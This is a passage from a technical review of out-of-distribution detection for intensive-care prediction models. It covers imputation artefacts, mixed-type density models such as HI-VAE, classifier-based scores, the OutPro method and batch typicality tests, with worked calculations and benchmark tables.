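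The features also differed in ways that matter for particular diagnoses. Of the 14 variables in the 2020 study, only glucose and blood pH were laboratory values. None measured kidney function directly, so any density model, however good, had to detect renal failure through indirect signs such as blood pressure and acidity. The Amsterdam features included creatinine and urea, the standard blood markers of kidney function, and C-reactive protein, an inflammation marker that often rises in COVID-19.

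Missing values can do more than hide a difference. Ulmer and colleagues standardised the features and replaced missing values with the column's mean, which puts a patient exactly at the centre of the data on those features. Suppose that nearly all training patients have pH measurements and that a new group has none. Apart from the seven measurement counts, pH supplies 35 features. They would add about 35 to an ordinary patient's squared distance from the centre but nothing to that of a patient in the new group. If all 588 features were independent and Gaussian, and the group differed in no other way, the exact density would have an AUROC of about

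$$\Phi\left(\frac{-35}{\sqrt{1{,}176 + 1{,}106}}\right) \approx 0.23 .$$

The measurement counts would offset part of this, because a count of zero is itself unusual. But a group that doctors monitor less closely could still look more ordinary than the training patients because its records are incomplete. Azizmalayeri and colleagues avoided the problem by removing patients with missing values in the chosen features. This changes the question slightly, because staff monitored the remaining patients more completely.

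The way researchers split the data could also affect the scores. The 21,139 MIMIC-III stays came from 18,094 patients, and the Amsterdam data had 58,142 daily records from 15,753 patients. If a random split places one of a patient's records in the training data and another in the test data, the test record will resemble the training data more than a new patient's would. In 2026, Wu and colleagues measured this effect on six non-clinical tasks by replacing the in-distribution test rows with rows from people or organisations absent from the training data. The AUROCs of all eight detectors fell by 5 to 16 points. A hospital that wants a realistic estimate should therefore keep all of a patient's records on one side of the split.

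### Building a test for a particular hospital

Since results vary so much with the group and the data, Zadorozhny and colleagues recommend that each hospital test detectors on its own records. They propose three kinds of OOD groups:

- Patients outside fixed entry criteria, such as an age limit.
- Patients outside criteria that can change during a stay, such as receiving a certain treatment.
- Patients with a disease that is new or rare in the training data.

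To test a detector, a hospital can most easily use the records it excluded when it built its predictor, because this requires no retraining. If there are too few, it can withhold groups from training, but it must then train a separate detector for each group.

They also advise checking the scores of patients with the less common outcome, because a low overall alarm rate can hide a high rate in this group. In Amsterdam, 15% of the last-day records would be about 2,350 patients, of whom roughly 115 died or returned to intensive care. Suppose a detector flags 20% of these 115 patients and 4.2% of the others. Its overall alarm rate is still 5%, but it marks the prediction as unreliable for one in five of the patients the predictor is meant to find. Lowering the threshold would reduce these alarms, but the detector would also miss more OOD patients.

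A detector can also correctly flag a patient for a clinically irrelevant reason. To check for this, Zadorozhny and colleagues use SHAP values, which divide a patient's novelty score into each feature's contribution. In one test, they split the patients by a single feature, such as heart rate, then train the detector on one group and score the other. Heart rate should then account for a large share of the score. In another test, doctors review the most unusual test patients and the features that contributed most to their scores, and judge whether the explanation makes medical sense.

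Both tests have limits. When several features carry the same information, SHAP can spread the credit among them, so that none looks important. Calculating SHAP values for one patient took under two seconds with PPCA or the autoencoder, but 24 seconds with the flow and 68 with local outlier factor. That is acceptable for examining a few patients, but it could be too slow if every warning needed an immediate explanation.

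These guidelines still require someone to think of the right groups in advance. Their test for new diseases can show how a detector responds to one disease, such as COVID-19, but the next disease may change different measurements.

### When a missed group also gets worse predictions

Failing to flag a group does little harm if the predictor works equally well for it. In the 2020 study, most mortality predictors trained on MIMIC-III without Black patients reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 on that group, close to the 0.85 they reached on the whole cohort. For patients with thyroid disorders, nearly all reached 0.81. By the standard Wu and colleagues propose, a detector should accept a group like this because the possible outcomes have not changed.

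Ulmer and colleagues single out emergency and urgent admissions as the dangerous case. When they withheld this group from MIMIC-III, the detectors were barely better than chance at recognising it. Apart from one network that did poorly on nearly every group, the predictors reached AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.75 on these patients, compared with 0.86 to 0.88 on elective admissions when those were withheld instead. A hospital using a model trained without these patients would receive confident but less accurate estimates of their risk of death, and doctors would have to treat several of them before anyone noticed the drop in accuracy.

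The drop is partly due to the experiment's design. Excluding emergency and urgent admissions left only about 2,000 of the usual 14,800 stays for training the predictors. In eICU, where the corresponding group was only 3% as large as the training set, one of the networks scored 0.82 on that group and 0.84 on eICU as a whole. The MIMIC-III result shows that predictions can be much worse for a missed group, but it doesn't show that they would usually be this poor for emergency patients if the model were trained on most of a hospital's records.

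Many later studies still test predictors only on familiar data, and *Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* describes their performance on unfamiliar data as unchecked and inconsistent. A newer study, *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, by Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025), again including Cinà, compares familiar and unfamiliar data directly. They used records from 44,837 patients at three Dutch hospitals to predict death or a return to intensive care within seven days of discharge. They trained a predictor and an autoencoder on each hospital's data and examined how predictions changed as the autoencoder's novelty score rose.

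Cardiac surgery was the main difference between the hospitals. OLVG, in Amsterdam, performs it, but Maasstad, in Rotterdam, does not. The novelty scores that the two hospitals' autoencoders gave OLVG's patients had a correlation of 0.481, which rose to 0.874 when cardiac surgery patients were excluded. At the third hospital, Amsterdam UMC, 2.2% of cardiac surgery patients died or returned within seven days. The Maasstad predictor gave these patients an average risk of 6.0%, almost three times the actual rate.

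The OLVG predictor did even worse, with an average of 8.5%, although it had trained on many cardiac surgery patients. It still ranked the Amsterdam UMC patients by risk almost as well as the local predictor, with an AUROC of 0.756 against 0.773. But the risks it predicted were wrong, and an autoencoder trained only on patients' features has no direct way to detect that.

Novelty scores were most informative above the 99th percentile, where all the predictors became less accurate. A threshold set at the 99th percentile of scores in an Amsterdam UMC test set would flag about 30 of its roughly 3,030 patients. About 1,440 of the patients in the test set had undergone cardiac surgery, so nearly all of their overestimated risks would reach doctors without a warning.

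## Do density models built for mixed data types find the missed groups?

In 2020, Ulmer and colleagues suggested that a density model designed for tables might detect the patient groups that PPCA and the autoencoder had missed. Azizmalayeri and colleagues later tested one such model, HI-VAE, on eICU and MIMIC-IV. On average, it detected no patient group better than a plain VAE did, and it was much worse at detecting patients from another database. It was still reasonable to expect an improvement, because hospital tables contain many values that a continuous density handles badly.

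### Spikes at imputed and repeated values

A continuous density can rise without limit at a value that many records share exactly, and imputation creates such values. Suppose a laboratory measurement follows a standard Gaussian, but half the patients have no measurement and the hospital enters the mean, 0, for them. A flexible model can describe this column as an equal mixture of a broad Gaussian and a spike of width 0.01:

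$$p(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}N(x;\,0,\,1) + \tfrac{1}{2}N(x;\,0,\,0.01^2).$$

At 0, the spike is 100 times as high as a Gaussian of width 1 with the same weight, which adds $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ nats to the log-density of each imputed value. The log-density is 3.0 at an imputed value and averages −2.0 over measured ones. A patient without the measurement could therefore have another value 3.3 standard deviations from its mean and still look as typical as the average patient with complete data. A single Gaussian fitted to the same column cannot form a spike, so the imputed patient would gain only about 1 nat.

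The gain grows when one missing variable affects many columns. In Ulmer and colleagues' data, blood pH supplies 35 features besides the measurement counts. If these were independent and half the training patients lacked all of them, a patient without pH measurements would gain about 179 nats. If only 1% of training patients lacked them, the gain would still be about 174 nats, because their rarity reduces the gain by only $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$.

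Training pushes the model to narrow the spike further. Narrowing it from a width of 0.01 to 0.001 adds another 2.3 nats per imputed value, so the size of the advantage depends on when training stops and on numerical precision.

Spikes can also appear without imputation. Both intensive-care studies summarised each variable over periods as short as the first 10% of the recording, when a patient may have had only one pH measurement. The minimum, maximum and mean are then equal, and the standard deviation is 0. A flexible model can place a spike wherever one of these equalities holds, which makes a patient measured once look more typical than one measured several times.

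### Numeric codes for categories

Categories cause a different problem because their codes are arbitrary. Suppose half the training patients had elective admissions, coded 1, half had emergency admissions, coded 3, and none had urgent admissions, coded 2. A Gaussian fitted to these codes has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so it gives urgent admissions the highest density even though the training data contains none. If emergency were coded 2 and urgent 3, the Gaussian would have mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.5, and the log density of an urgent admission would be 4 nats lower than that of the other two types.

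Giving each category its own column of zeros and ones removes the artificial order, but a Gaussian still fits these columns badly. If 1% of patients have a certain diagnosis, a 1 in that column lies almost 10 standard deviations above the mean. The Gaussian gives these patients a log-density 49.5 nats lower than everyone else's, whereas the correct difference in log-probability is 4.6 nats. It could therefore flag patients with a rare diagnosis that was well represented in the training data.

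A more flexible model would place one spike at 0 and another at 1, and the ranking would then depend on their widths. If the spike at 1 happened to be 100 times narrower, the rare diagnosis would have about the same density as its absence.

### Adding noise to discrete values

For whole numbers with a natural order, a standard remedy is dequantization, which replaces each value $k$ with $k + u$, where $u$ is random noise between 0 and 1. A continuous density of the noisy values then gives a bound on the probability of the original number:

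$$\mathbb{E}_u\left[\log p(k+u)\right] \;\le\; \log\int_0^1 p(k+u)\,du = \log P(k).$$

Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the model can no longer gain without limit by narrowing a spike.

Dequantization suits pixel values, measurement counts and scores on the Glasgow coma scale, because neighbouring numbers have similar meanings. Zadorozhny and colleagues point out that it does not apply to categories with no intrinsic order. Noise would turn diagnosis codes into neighbouring intervals on a line. A perfect model could still give each interval the right probability, but a smooth network would have to learn abrupt jumps between unrelated diagnoses, and its errors would depend on which diagnoses happened to have adjacent codes.

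Adding noise does not solve the problem of imputed values either. Noise of one rounding step is not justified, because an imputed mean is not a rounded measurement. Noise as wide as the column's natural spread would remove the spike but would also give the patient an invented measurement.

### HI-VAE: a separate distribution for each column

Another approach is to give each column a distribution that suits its type. *Handling Incomplete Heterogeneous Data using VAEs* (Nazábal, Olmos and colleagues, 2018) introduces HI-VAE, which does this. Natural choices are a Gaussian for measurements that can take any value, a lognormal for positive ones, a Poisson for counts and a list of probabilities for categories. If the categories are ordered, the probabilities can take the order into account.

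*A Variational Autoencoder for Heterogeneous Temporal and Longitudinal Data* (2022) gives the model's joint density as

$$p(x, z) = p(z)\prod_{j=1}^{d} p_j\left(x_j \mid \gamma_j(z)\right),$$

where $z$ stands for the hidden values and $\gamma_j(z)$ for the parameters of column $j$'s distribution. Once $z$ is known, the columns are independent, so $z$ has to carry all the relations between them. To help with this, Nazábal and colleagues use a mixture of Gaussians for the hidden values and a shared network that constructs the parameters for all columns.

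For example, suppose for a given $z$ a patient's standardised heart rate is one standard deviation above its predicted mean, the patient has four pH measurements where the predicted mean is five, and their type of admission has a predicted probability of 0.2. The three columns contribute −1.42, −1.74 and −1.61 nats, for a total of −4.77. The calculation never uses the category code as a number, so relabelling the categories cannot change the score.

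An encoder network needs an input of fixed length, so HI-VAE enters zeros for missing values. The training objective, however, includes only the set $O$ of observed columns:

$$\mathcal{L}(x_O) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x_O)}\left[\sum_{j\in O}\log p_j\left(x_j\mid\gamma_j(z)\right)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left(q(z\mid x_O)\,\|\,p(z)\right).$$

Here $z$ includes the choice of mixture component. As *Unsupervised Imputation of Non-ignorably Missing Data Using Importance-Weighted Autoencoders* (2021) explains, the encoder then approximates the distribution of the hidden values given only the observed data. The model does not have to assign a density to the zeros, so they do not create a spike.

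The bound $\mathcal{L}$ can score a row, but missing values still affect it because the sum has fewer terms. An independent, standardised Gaussian column contributes −1.42 nats on average, so leaving out 35 of them raises a patient's score by about 50 nats. If the same columns had a standard deviation of 0.1, each would contribute +0.88 nats on average, and missing values would lower the score. Changing the units shifts the scores of all complete records by the same constant, but it changes how they compare with incomplete records. A fairer comparison would use only patients with the same columns missing, although there may be few of them.

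HI-VAE also assumes that missingness is ignorable. Roughly, this means that whether a value is missing does not depend on the value itself, given the observed data. This assumption is doubtful in intensive care, where doctors often order a test because they suspect an abnormal result. If a new group differs mainly in which tests its patients receive, HI-VAE can detect the difference only through other columns, such as measurement counts.

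### Separating clean cells from outliers

The model that Ulmer and colleagues named as a possible remedy was a related one, the robust variational autoencoder of Eduardo, Nazábal and colleagues (2020). It scores individual cells of the table as well as whole rows. Each cell comes either from a clean component, which depends on the hidden values, or from a broad outlier component, which does not:

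$$p(x_j\mid z) = \alpha\,p_{\text{clean}}(x_j\mid z) + (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{out}}(x_j).$$

Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a cell is an outlier. Suppose that 95% of cells are clean, the clean component is a standard Gaussian and the outlier component is a Gaussian with standard deviation 10. A value of 1 has a 0.9% probability of being an outlier, and a value of 5 has a 99.9% probability. The mixture's log-density at 5 is 5.4 nats below its value at the centre, compared with 12.5 nats for the clean Gaussian alone. A few corrupted cells in the training data therefore distort the clean component less. One way to score a row is to add up its cells' log-densities.

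This design could help find a group in which a familiar relation between measurements has changed. In the earlier example, heart rate and blood pressure had a correlation of 0.8 in the training data and −0.8 in the new group. For a patient whose heart rate is 1.5 standard deviations above average, the expected blood pressure based on the training data is 1.2 standard deviations above average, and values vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.6. If the patient's blood pressure is actually 1.5 standard deviations below average, it is 4.5 of these smaller standard deviations from the expected value. With the same outlier component as before, its probability of being an outlier is about 99%. This works only if the model's hidden values preserve the relation, and the result would not identify which of the two measurements was abnormal.

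The robust model would do little to detect a group in which 588 independent features each shift by 0.1, because no single cell stands out. Ulmer and colleagues left testing the model on patient groups to future work, and the 2023 benchmark did not include it.

### HI-VAE's results on intensive-care records

The plain VAE is the natural comparison for HI-VAE. The table shows AUROCs from Azizmalayeri and colleagues, with the variation between repeated runs. In the first two rows, the first database supplied the training data and the second supplied the OOD data.

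| Test | HI-VAE | VAE |
|---|---|---|
| eICU / MIMIC-IV | 0.567 ± 0.016 | 0.958 ± 0.002 |
| MIMIC-IV / eICU | 0.688 ± 0.088 | 0.998 ± 0.000 |
| Age, eICU | 0.444 ± 0.021 | 0.501 ± 0.004 |
| Ethnicity, eICU (trained on white patients) | 0.443 ± 0.012 | 0.554 ± 0.007 |
| Sex, eICU | 0.429 ± 0.004 | 0.507 ± 0.002 |
| Age, MIMIC-IV | 0.568 ± 0.100 | 0.570 ± 0.004 |
| Care unit, MIMIC-IV | 0.791 ± 0.134 | 0.797 ± 0.006 |
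| Same-day surgery, MIMIC-IV | 0.590 ± 0.180 | 0.632 ± 0.012 |
| One feature × 1,000, eICU | 0.501 ± 0.002 | 0.899 ± 0.007 |
| One feature × 1,000, MIMIC-IV | 0.520 ± 0.020 | 0.866 ± 0.021 |

After training on eICU, HI-VAE barely detected MIMIC-IV patients as out-of-distribution. Within eICU, it assigned slightly higher likelihoods to patients from the withheld groups than to its training population.

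The care-unit result looks better, but it varied widely between runs. HI-VAE's average of 0.791 was almost the same as the VAE's, with more than 20 times the variation. At the threshold that caught 95% of patients from other units, HI-VAE wrongly flagged an average of 44.5% of cardiovascular patients, the lowest rate of any detector in the benchmark, compared with 71.9% for the VAE. But HI-VAE's rate varied by 21.9 points between runs, so some of the trained models may have been very good and others poor. A hospital would install one trained model, and without labelled OOD patients to test it on, the hospital could not know whether that model was a good one.

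### Possible causes of the poor results

Azizmalayeri and colleagues do not explain why HI-VAE did so much worse than the VAE, so the following explanations are conjectures.

HI-VAE may have failed to improve on the VAE partly because only two of the 593 eICU features, sex and ethnicity, are unordered categories. The benchmark also excluded patients with missing values in the chosen features, so HI-VAE's method of handling missing values had no effect. Neither fact explains why HI-VAE did worse than the VAE.

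The tests with multiplied features offer a better clue. In eICU, HI-VAE's AUROC stayed at 0.50 whether the factor was 10, 100 or 1,000. A Gaussian likelihood with fixed parameters should react strongly to a value 1,000 times too large. The result would make sense if the scoring program standardised each batch of patients by that batch's own mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. Multiplying a column by 1,000 throughout the batch would then have no effect on the standardised values:

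$$\frac{1{,}000\,x - 1{,}000\,m}{1{,}000\,s} = \frac{x - m}{s}.$$

The same step would remove differences in average and spread between two hospital databases, which could explain the poor results on patients from elsewhere. Differences in how features relate to each other would remain, so the detector could still work on some groups. Rescoring the same patients with the training data's mean and standard deviation would test this explanation.

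The problem could also lie in the choice of score. Azizmalayeri and colleagues do not state whether they used the bound, a reconstruction error or another quantity for HI-VAE. For the eICU splits by age, sex and ethnicity in the table, catching 95% of the OOD patients meant flagging essentially all in-distribution patients. Essentially all in-distribution patients were therefore rated at least as unusual as the 5% of OOD patients with the lowest scores. This would happen if many patients had tied scores, for example because a numerical limit gave different patients the same score.

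The variation between runs may come from training. When a Gaussian column's prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.01, the typical gradient with respect to its mean is 100 times as large as for a column whose errors have a standard deviation of 1. A few highly predictable columns could therefore dominate training, and the random starting weights could affect which ones do. Retraining HI-VAE with a minimum value for the standard deviations would test whether this causes the variation.

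### Other ways to score mixed tables

Newer models avoid some of these problems. A language model can score a row written out as text by adding the log-probabilities of its tokens, the pieces of text it processes. Every column then contributes a probability of at most 1, and "not measured" is an ordinary entry. But the score depends on the format. Recording pH as 7.38 instead of 7.4 adds a digit, which lowers the score by 2.3 nats if the model assigns all ten digits equal probability. Diffusion models for tables can add Gaussian noise to numbers and randomly replace categories, so neither kind of column has to be converted to the other.

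The in-context density estimator of Marszałek and colleagues does not need to be fitted to each new table, but this does not solve the problem of imputed values. If half the values in a column are exactly equal, no finite density describes the column correctly, however the model learned it.

A simple flow may avoid the worst effects of spikes without treating categories specially. Kim and colleagues report that NICE performs well on tables with mostly categorical columns. NICE's determinant is the same for every record, so the highest possible score under a well-fitted model is only half a nat per feature above the average, as with a single Gaussian. More flexible flows have no such limit, which might be one reason they did not outperform NICE on ADBench.

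Spikes in density may also have contributed to the likelihood reversal in MIMIC-IV, because the masked autoregressive flow can produce them. If staff outside the cardiovascular unit measured some variables less often, more of their patients would have had only one measurement of a variable in a given period, which would make several features equal. The flow could have given these records a very high density. Retraining the flow without the statistics for short periods would show whether the reversal depends on them.

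## What is gained by using the prediction task or by testing groups of records?

A mixed-type density model describes each column more accurately, but it still scores how rare a record is across all columns, whether or not they matter for the prediction. A hospital can also use the known outcomes of its training patients and test new patients' records in groups instead of one at a time.

### A density read from a classifier

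Besides the robust autoencoder, Ulmer and colleagues suggested a hybrid model for the missed patient groups. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, showed how to get such a model from an ordinary classifier. For each class $y$, a classifier computes a number $f_y(x)$, called a logit, and converts the logits into class probabilities. Grathwohl and colleagues treat $e^{f_y(x)}$ as a joint density of record and class, up to a constant. Summing over the classes gives a density for the record alone:

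$$\log p(x) = \log \sum_y e^{f_y(x)} - \log Z .$$

Nobody can compute the constant $Z$ for a large network, but it is the same for every record, so it does not affect the ranking.

Suppose a mortality predictor gives one patient the logits 2 and 0 and another patient 7 and 5. Both patients have an 88% probability of the first class, because the probability depends only on the difference between the logits. But the log-sum-exp of the logits, which equals the log density up to a constant, is 2.13 for the first patient and 7.13 for the second, so the second has a density about 148 times as high. Ordinary training depends only on the class probabilities, so it leaves this difference in density undetermined.

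Grathwohl and colleagues therefore train the network on both parts of $\log p(x,y) = \log p(y\mid x) + \log p(x)$. The first part is the usual classification objective. For the second, they generate artificial inputs by starting from noise or earlier samples and moving in small, partly random steps towards higher density. They then adjust the network to raise the log-sum-exp at training inputs and lower it at the artificial ones. With CIFAR-10 as training data, Grathwohl and colleagues report these AUROCs:

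| Score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, log-likelihood | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Hybrid model, log-density | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Hybrid model, size of the density's gradient | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Hybrid model, highest class probability | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary classifier, highest class probability | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.62 |

The hybrid density does not show the reversal on house numbers, but it is the weakest of the hybrid model's three scores. The gradient score flags inputs where the log-density changes quickly, on the theory that a dense point outside the typical set lies on a narrow peak. That theory fails for the two Gaussians in 100 dimensions, where the gradient's size equals the distance from the centre, so the score ranks records exactly as the density does.

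Training regularly diverged, and Grathwohl and colleagues had to restart it with other settings. Without $Z$ they could not measure the fit directly, so they looked at generated images, which is much harder to do with generated patient records. The sampler would also need changes for columns such as type of admission, whose values cannot change in small steps.

None of the three intensive-care studies tested this model on patient groups. The closest evidence is for the energy score, which Azizmalayeri and colleagues included in their benchmark. It computes the same log-sum-exp from a predictor trained in the ordinary way. Across three types of predictor, its AUROCs were 0.46 to 0.48 for age in eICU, 0.47 to 0.52 for ethnicity and 0.66 to 0.78 for care unit in MIMIC-IV. The highest class probability did almost as well. With the simplest network trained on MIMIC-IV, the energy score had an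 AUROC of only 0.14 on eICU patients, which means it usually rated them as more typical than MIMIC-IV patients.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested the same type of network without the second part of the training. When they multiplied one eICU feature by 10, the network had an AUROC of 0.40, and with a factor of 1,000 it fell to 0.14. Far from the training data, such a network's logits usually keep growing, and the log-sum-exp grows with them. Lowering the density at artificial inputs might correct this. But a perfectly trained hybrid model would give the exact density, and even that reaches an AUROC of only 0.55 in the illustration with 588 small, independent shifts.

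### Distances between a predictor's internal features

The Mahalanobis score also starts from a trained classifier, but it uses the features inside the network instead of the logits. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, a 2018 paper, computes the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ shared by all classes. The novelty score is the squared distance to the nearest class average:

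$$M(x) = \min_c\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h(x)-\mu_c),$$

where $h(x)$ is the feature vector of the new record.

Suppose a mortality predictor has two internal features with unit variance and no correlation. Survivors average (0, 0), patients who died average (4, 0), and both classes are equally common. A patient at (2, 0), halfway between the averages, has a predicted risk of 50% but a Mahalanobis score of only 4. A patient at (9, 0) has a predicted risk of almost 100% and a score of 25. A detector based on the predictor's uncertainty would flag the first patient, but the second is more unusual by the Mahalanobis score.

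The original method also changes the input slightly to bring it closer to the nearest class, then combines the distances from several layers with a logistic regression. Fitting the regression requires examples of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that classifying images by these distances works about as well as using the usual class probabilities, which supports the assumption that each class is roughly Gaussian.

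A network trained to predict mortality can discard differences between patients that do not affect mortality. Two patients with the same internal features get the same score, however much their records differ. On patient groups in intensive care, the score did about as well as PPCA on the original features.

### Comparing patients on the variables that predict the outcome

Lu and Ishwaran make this selection explicit. Their method, OutPro, published in August 2026, works with continuous outcomes and survival times, for which a detector has no classes to use. It first trains a random forest, a collection of decision trees, on the training records and their outcomes. Each path through a tree is a rule, such as "age over 50 and creatinine over 1.5", and selects a box-shaped region of the data. The procedure then has four steps:

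1. Remove one variable's condition from a rule and check whether outcomes in the enlarged box differ from those in the original. Variables that consistently change the outcomes form the selected set $S$ and receive weights $w_s$ according to their importance.
2. For a new patient, find all rules that the patient satisfies. Remove the conditions on each selected variable in turn, and count how often each training patient falls into the enlarged boxes.
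3. Rank the training patients by a proximity score and keep the top $K$, by default a tenth of the training set and at most 5,000.
4. Average the distance from the new patient to these $K$ patients, using only the selected variables.

If a training patient appears $n_s$ times after the removal of conditions on variable $s$, and $n$ times in total, the proximity score is

$$W = n\sum_{s\in S}\frac{n_s}{n}\left(1-\frac{n_s}{n}\right).$$

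It is high for training patients who appear often and whose appearances are spread evenly over the variables.

For example, suppose the forest selects age and creatinine, and the new patient is 60 with a creatinine of 2.0. This patient satisfies two rules, "age over 50 and creatinine over 1.5" and "age between 40 and 65 and creatinine over 1.8."

| Training patient | Age | Creatinine | Appearances without the age condition | Appearances without the creatinine condition | $W$ |
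|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 1.9 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 45 | 1.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 30 | 2.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Patient A satisfies both rules. Patient B fails the age condition of the first and the creatinine condition of the second, and patient C is too young for both. The balance between variables can arise only over several rules, because within a single rule, a patient who fails one condition appears only in the enlarged box without that condition. Lu and Ishwaran's illustration shows a record in exactly two of one rule's three enlarged boxes, which their definition does not allow.

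With $K = 2$, the method keeps A and B. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 years for age and 0.5 for creatinine, and both columns have weight 0.5. The weighted sums of absolute differences are then 0.20 for A and 1.05 for B, so the new patient's score is about 0.63. Another 60-year-old with a creatinine of 5.0 satisfies the same two rules. If these were the forest's only rules for such patients, both patients would get the same prediction, but the second patient's score would be 3.63. An extreme value in a column outside $S$ would add nothing to the score.

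### What the benchmarks show

Lu and Ishwaran tested OutPro with several distance measures against 15 other detectors. They report the area under the precision-recall curve, which is the share of flagged records that are anomalous, averaged over detection rates.

Their first test used artificial data with 20 independent features, five of which affected the outcome. They took the two features that a separate model ranked as most predictive and shifted them by 0.05 to 2 standard deviations. A shifted record counted as anomalous only if a value left the range of the training distribution, which happens to about 3% of records at the smallest shift. OutPro with a product of the differences had the best average rank at every shift size, and the sum of absolute differences (the Manhattan distance) came second.

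The second test used 61 real regression datasets with 10 to 124 features and three kinds of artificial anomaly. Older methods that do not use outcomes, including local outlier factor, did best when the anomalies had values pushed into the tails of their columns but mostly within the observed range. OutPro did best when the anomalies broke the relations between columns and when they went beyond the observed range. On five gene-expression datasets with 78 to 240 patients and up to 881 features, OutPro again did best on anomalies that broke the relations between columns, but a nearest-neighbour density score did best on records outside the observed range.

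Lu and Ishwaran ranked five versions of OutPro on the 61 datasets to find out which of its parts matter. All five use the Manhattan distance, and a lower average rank is better.

| Version | Broken relations | Outside observed range | Values in the tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full OutPro | 2.88 | 1.40 | 1.23 | 1.84 |
| Selected variables, ordinary nearest neighbours | 1.47 | 2.82 | 2.30 | 2.33 |
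| All variables, neighbours from the forest | 2.91 | 2.94 | 3.89 | 3.25 |
| OutPro without weights | 3.38 | 3.42 | 3.80 | 3.53 |
| All variables, ordinary neighbours, no weights | 4.37 | 4.42 | 3.78 | 4.19 |

Variable selection and weighting account for much of the improvement. Adding them to ordinary nearest neighbours improves the average rank from 4.19 to 2.33. Finding neighbours with the forest improves it further, to 1.84, but worsens detection of broken relations.

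The design of the anomalies favours this approach. Lu and Ishwaran changed only the most predictive tenth of the features, which gives an advantage to a detector that compares records on predictive features. They also moved the anomalies with broken relations a long way from real records. Only 5% of draws from a standard Gaussian would lie that far from its centre. An interspersed patient group has no members this extreme.

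In the earlier illustrations, selecting variables can help or harm detection. Suppose a forest selects 30 of the 588 independent features. If one of the 30 shifts by 2.42 standard deviations, the AUROC of their exact density is about 0.69, compared with 0.55 for all 588. If the shifted feature is not among the 30, the AUROC is 0.50. If all 588 features shift by 0.1 standard deviations, restricting the density to 30 lowers the AUROC from 0.55 to 0.51, because it discards most of a weak signal.

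### The oesophageal cancer study

Lu and Ishwaran also applied OutPro to 6,142 patients who had undergone surgery for adenocarcinoma of the oesophagus, using 35 variables. They withheld patients with deeply invasive tumours that had spread to the lymph nodes if surgeons had removed at least a set number of nodes, and trained on everyone else. They ran this experiment 31 times, once for each minimum from 0 to 30. The score was a percentile, with 100 as the most unusual.

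When the minimum was zero, the experiment withheld every patient with this type of disease, and the average score was above the 95th percentile. This is encouraging because these patients are a real clinical group. But the detector's 35 input variables included tumour depth and the number of affected nodes, which directly defined the group, whereas Ulmer and colleagues' detectors had no such direct inputs for renal failure.

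As the minimum rose, the withheld patients looked less unusual. The average score fell below the 95th percentile at about 3 removed nodes for patients with one to six affected nodes, and at about 30 for those with seven or more. Surgeons do not know during the operation how many nodes are affected, so Lu and Ishwaran conclude that the results support removing about 30 when the surgeon suspects a deeply invasive tumour. In an earlier analysis of survival in the same registry, the recommended number was 29 to 50.

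The novelty scores add little support for that conclusion. Raising the minimum also moves patients with the same disease but fewer removed nodes into the training data, so the remaining withheld patients would score as less novel even if removing nodes had no effect on survival.

### Changes that a task-based score misses

OutPro is designed to ignore groups that differ from the training patients only in variables the forest did not select. This avoids warnings about irrelevant differences, but the forest selects variables using only the training patients. If none of them received a certain drug, the column recording it contains only zeros, so no tree can split on it and the forest cannot select it. OutPro would then give no warning about a new group of patients who all receive the drug, even if the drug greatly changed their risk. A density model of all columns could flag this group.

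The relation between features and outcome can also change while the features stay the same. Suppose a new treatment, started after the first 48 hours, halves mortality. Only 10% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% would then die, but the measurements that the predictor uses would look the same as before. Lu and Ishwaran acknowledge that OutPro cannot detect such a change. No detector that uses only patients' features can, so a hospital would have to compare predictions with actual outcomes.

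### Testing many records together

Interspersed groups are hard to detect because each patient provides little evidence. Evidence from many patients adds up. In the illustration with 588 independent features, a shift of 0.1 in every feature raises the average squared distance from the centre by 5.88. The standard deviation for one patient is $\sqrt{1{,}176} \approx 34.3$, but it is much smaller for the average of 200 patients:

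$$\frac{5.88}{\sqrt{1{,}176}} \approx 0.17, \qquad \frac{5.88}{\sqrt{1{,}176/200}} \approx 2.4 .$$

The log-likelihood is a constant minus half the squared distance, so it shifts by the same number of standard deviations in the opposite direction. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 68% of such batches.

Nalisnick and colleagues designed their typicality test for this situation. For a batch of $M$ records, the score is

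$$T_M = \left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}-\log p(x_m) - \hat{H}\right|,$$

where $\hat{H}$ is again the average negative log-likelihood of the training records. To set the threshold, they repeatedly draw batches of $M$ records, with replacement, from records held out of training. They compute the score of each batch and use the 99th percentile. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten, while it wrongly flagged about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches.

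They compared it with two-sample tests, which check whether two sets of records come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compared the distribution of log-likelihoods in the batch with that in the training data. Maximum mean discrepancy compared the records themselves, using the average similarity within each sample and the average similarity between the two samples. It measured similarity using gradients of the density model. The table shows the share of batches of ten images that each test flagged when the model was trained on FashionMNIST. NotMNIST consists of images of letters.

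| Model and OOD data | Typicality | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Maximum mean discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, MNIST | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Glow, NotMNIST | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| PixelCNN, MNIST | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| PixelCNN, NotMNIST | 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| VAE, MNIST | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| VAE, NotMNIST | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

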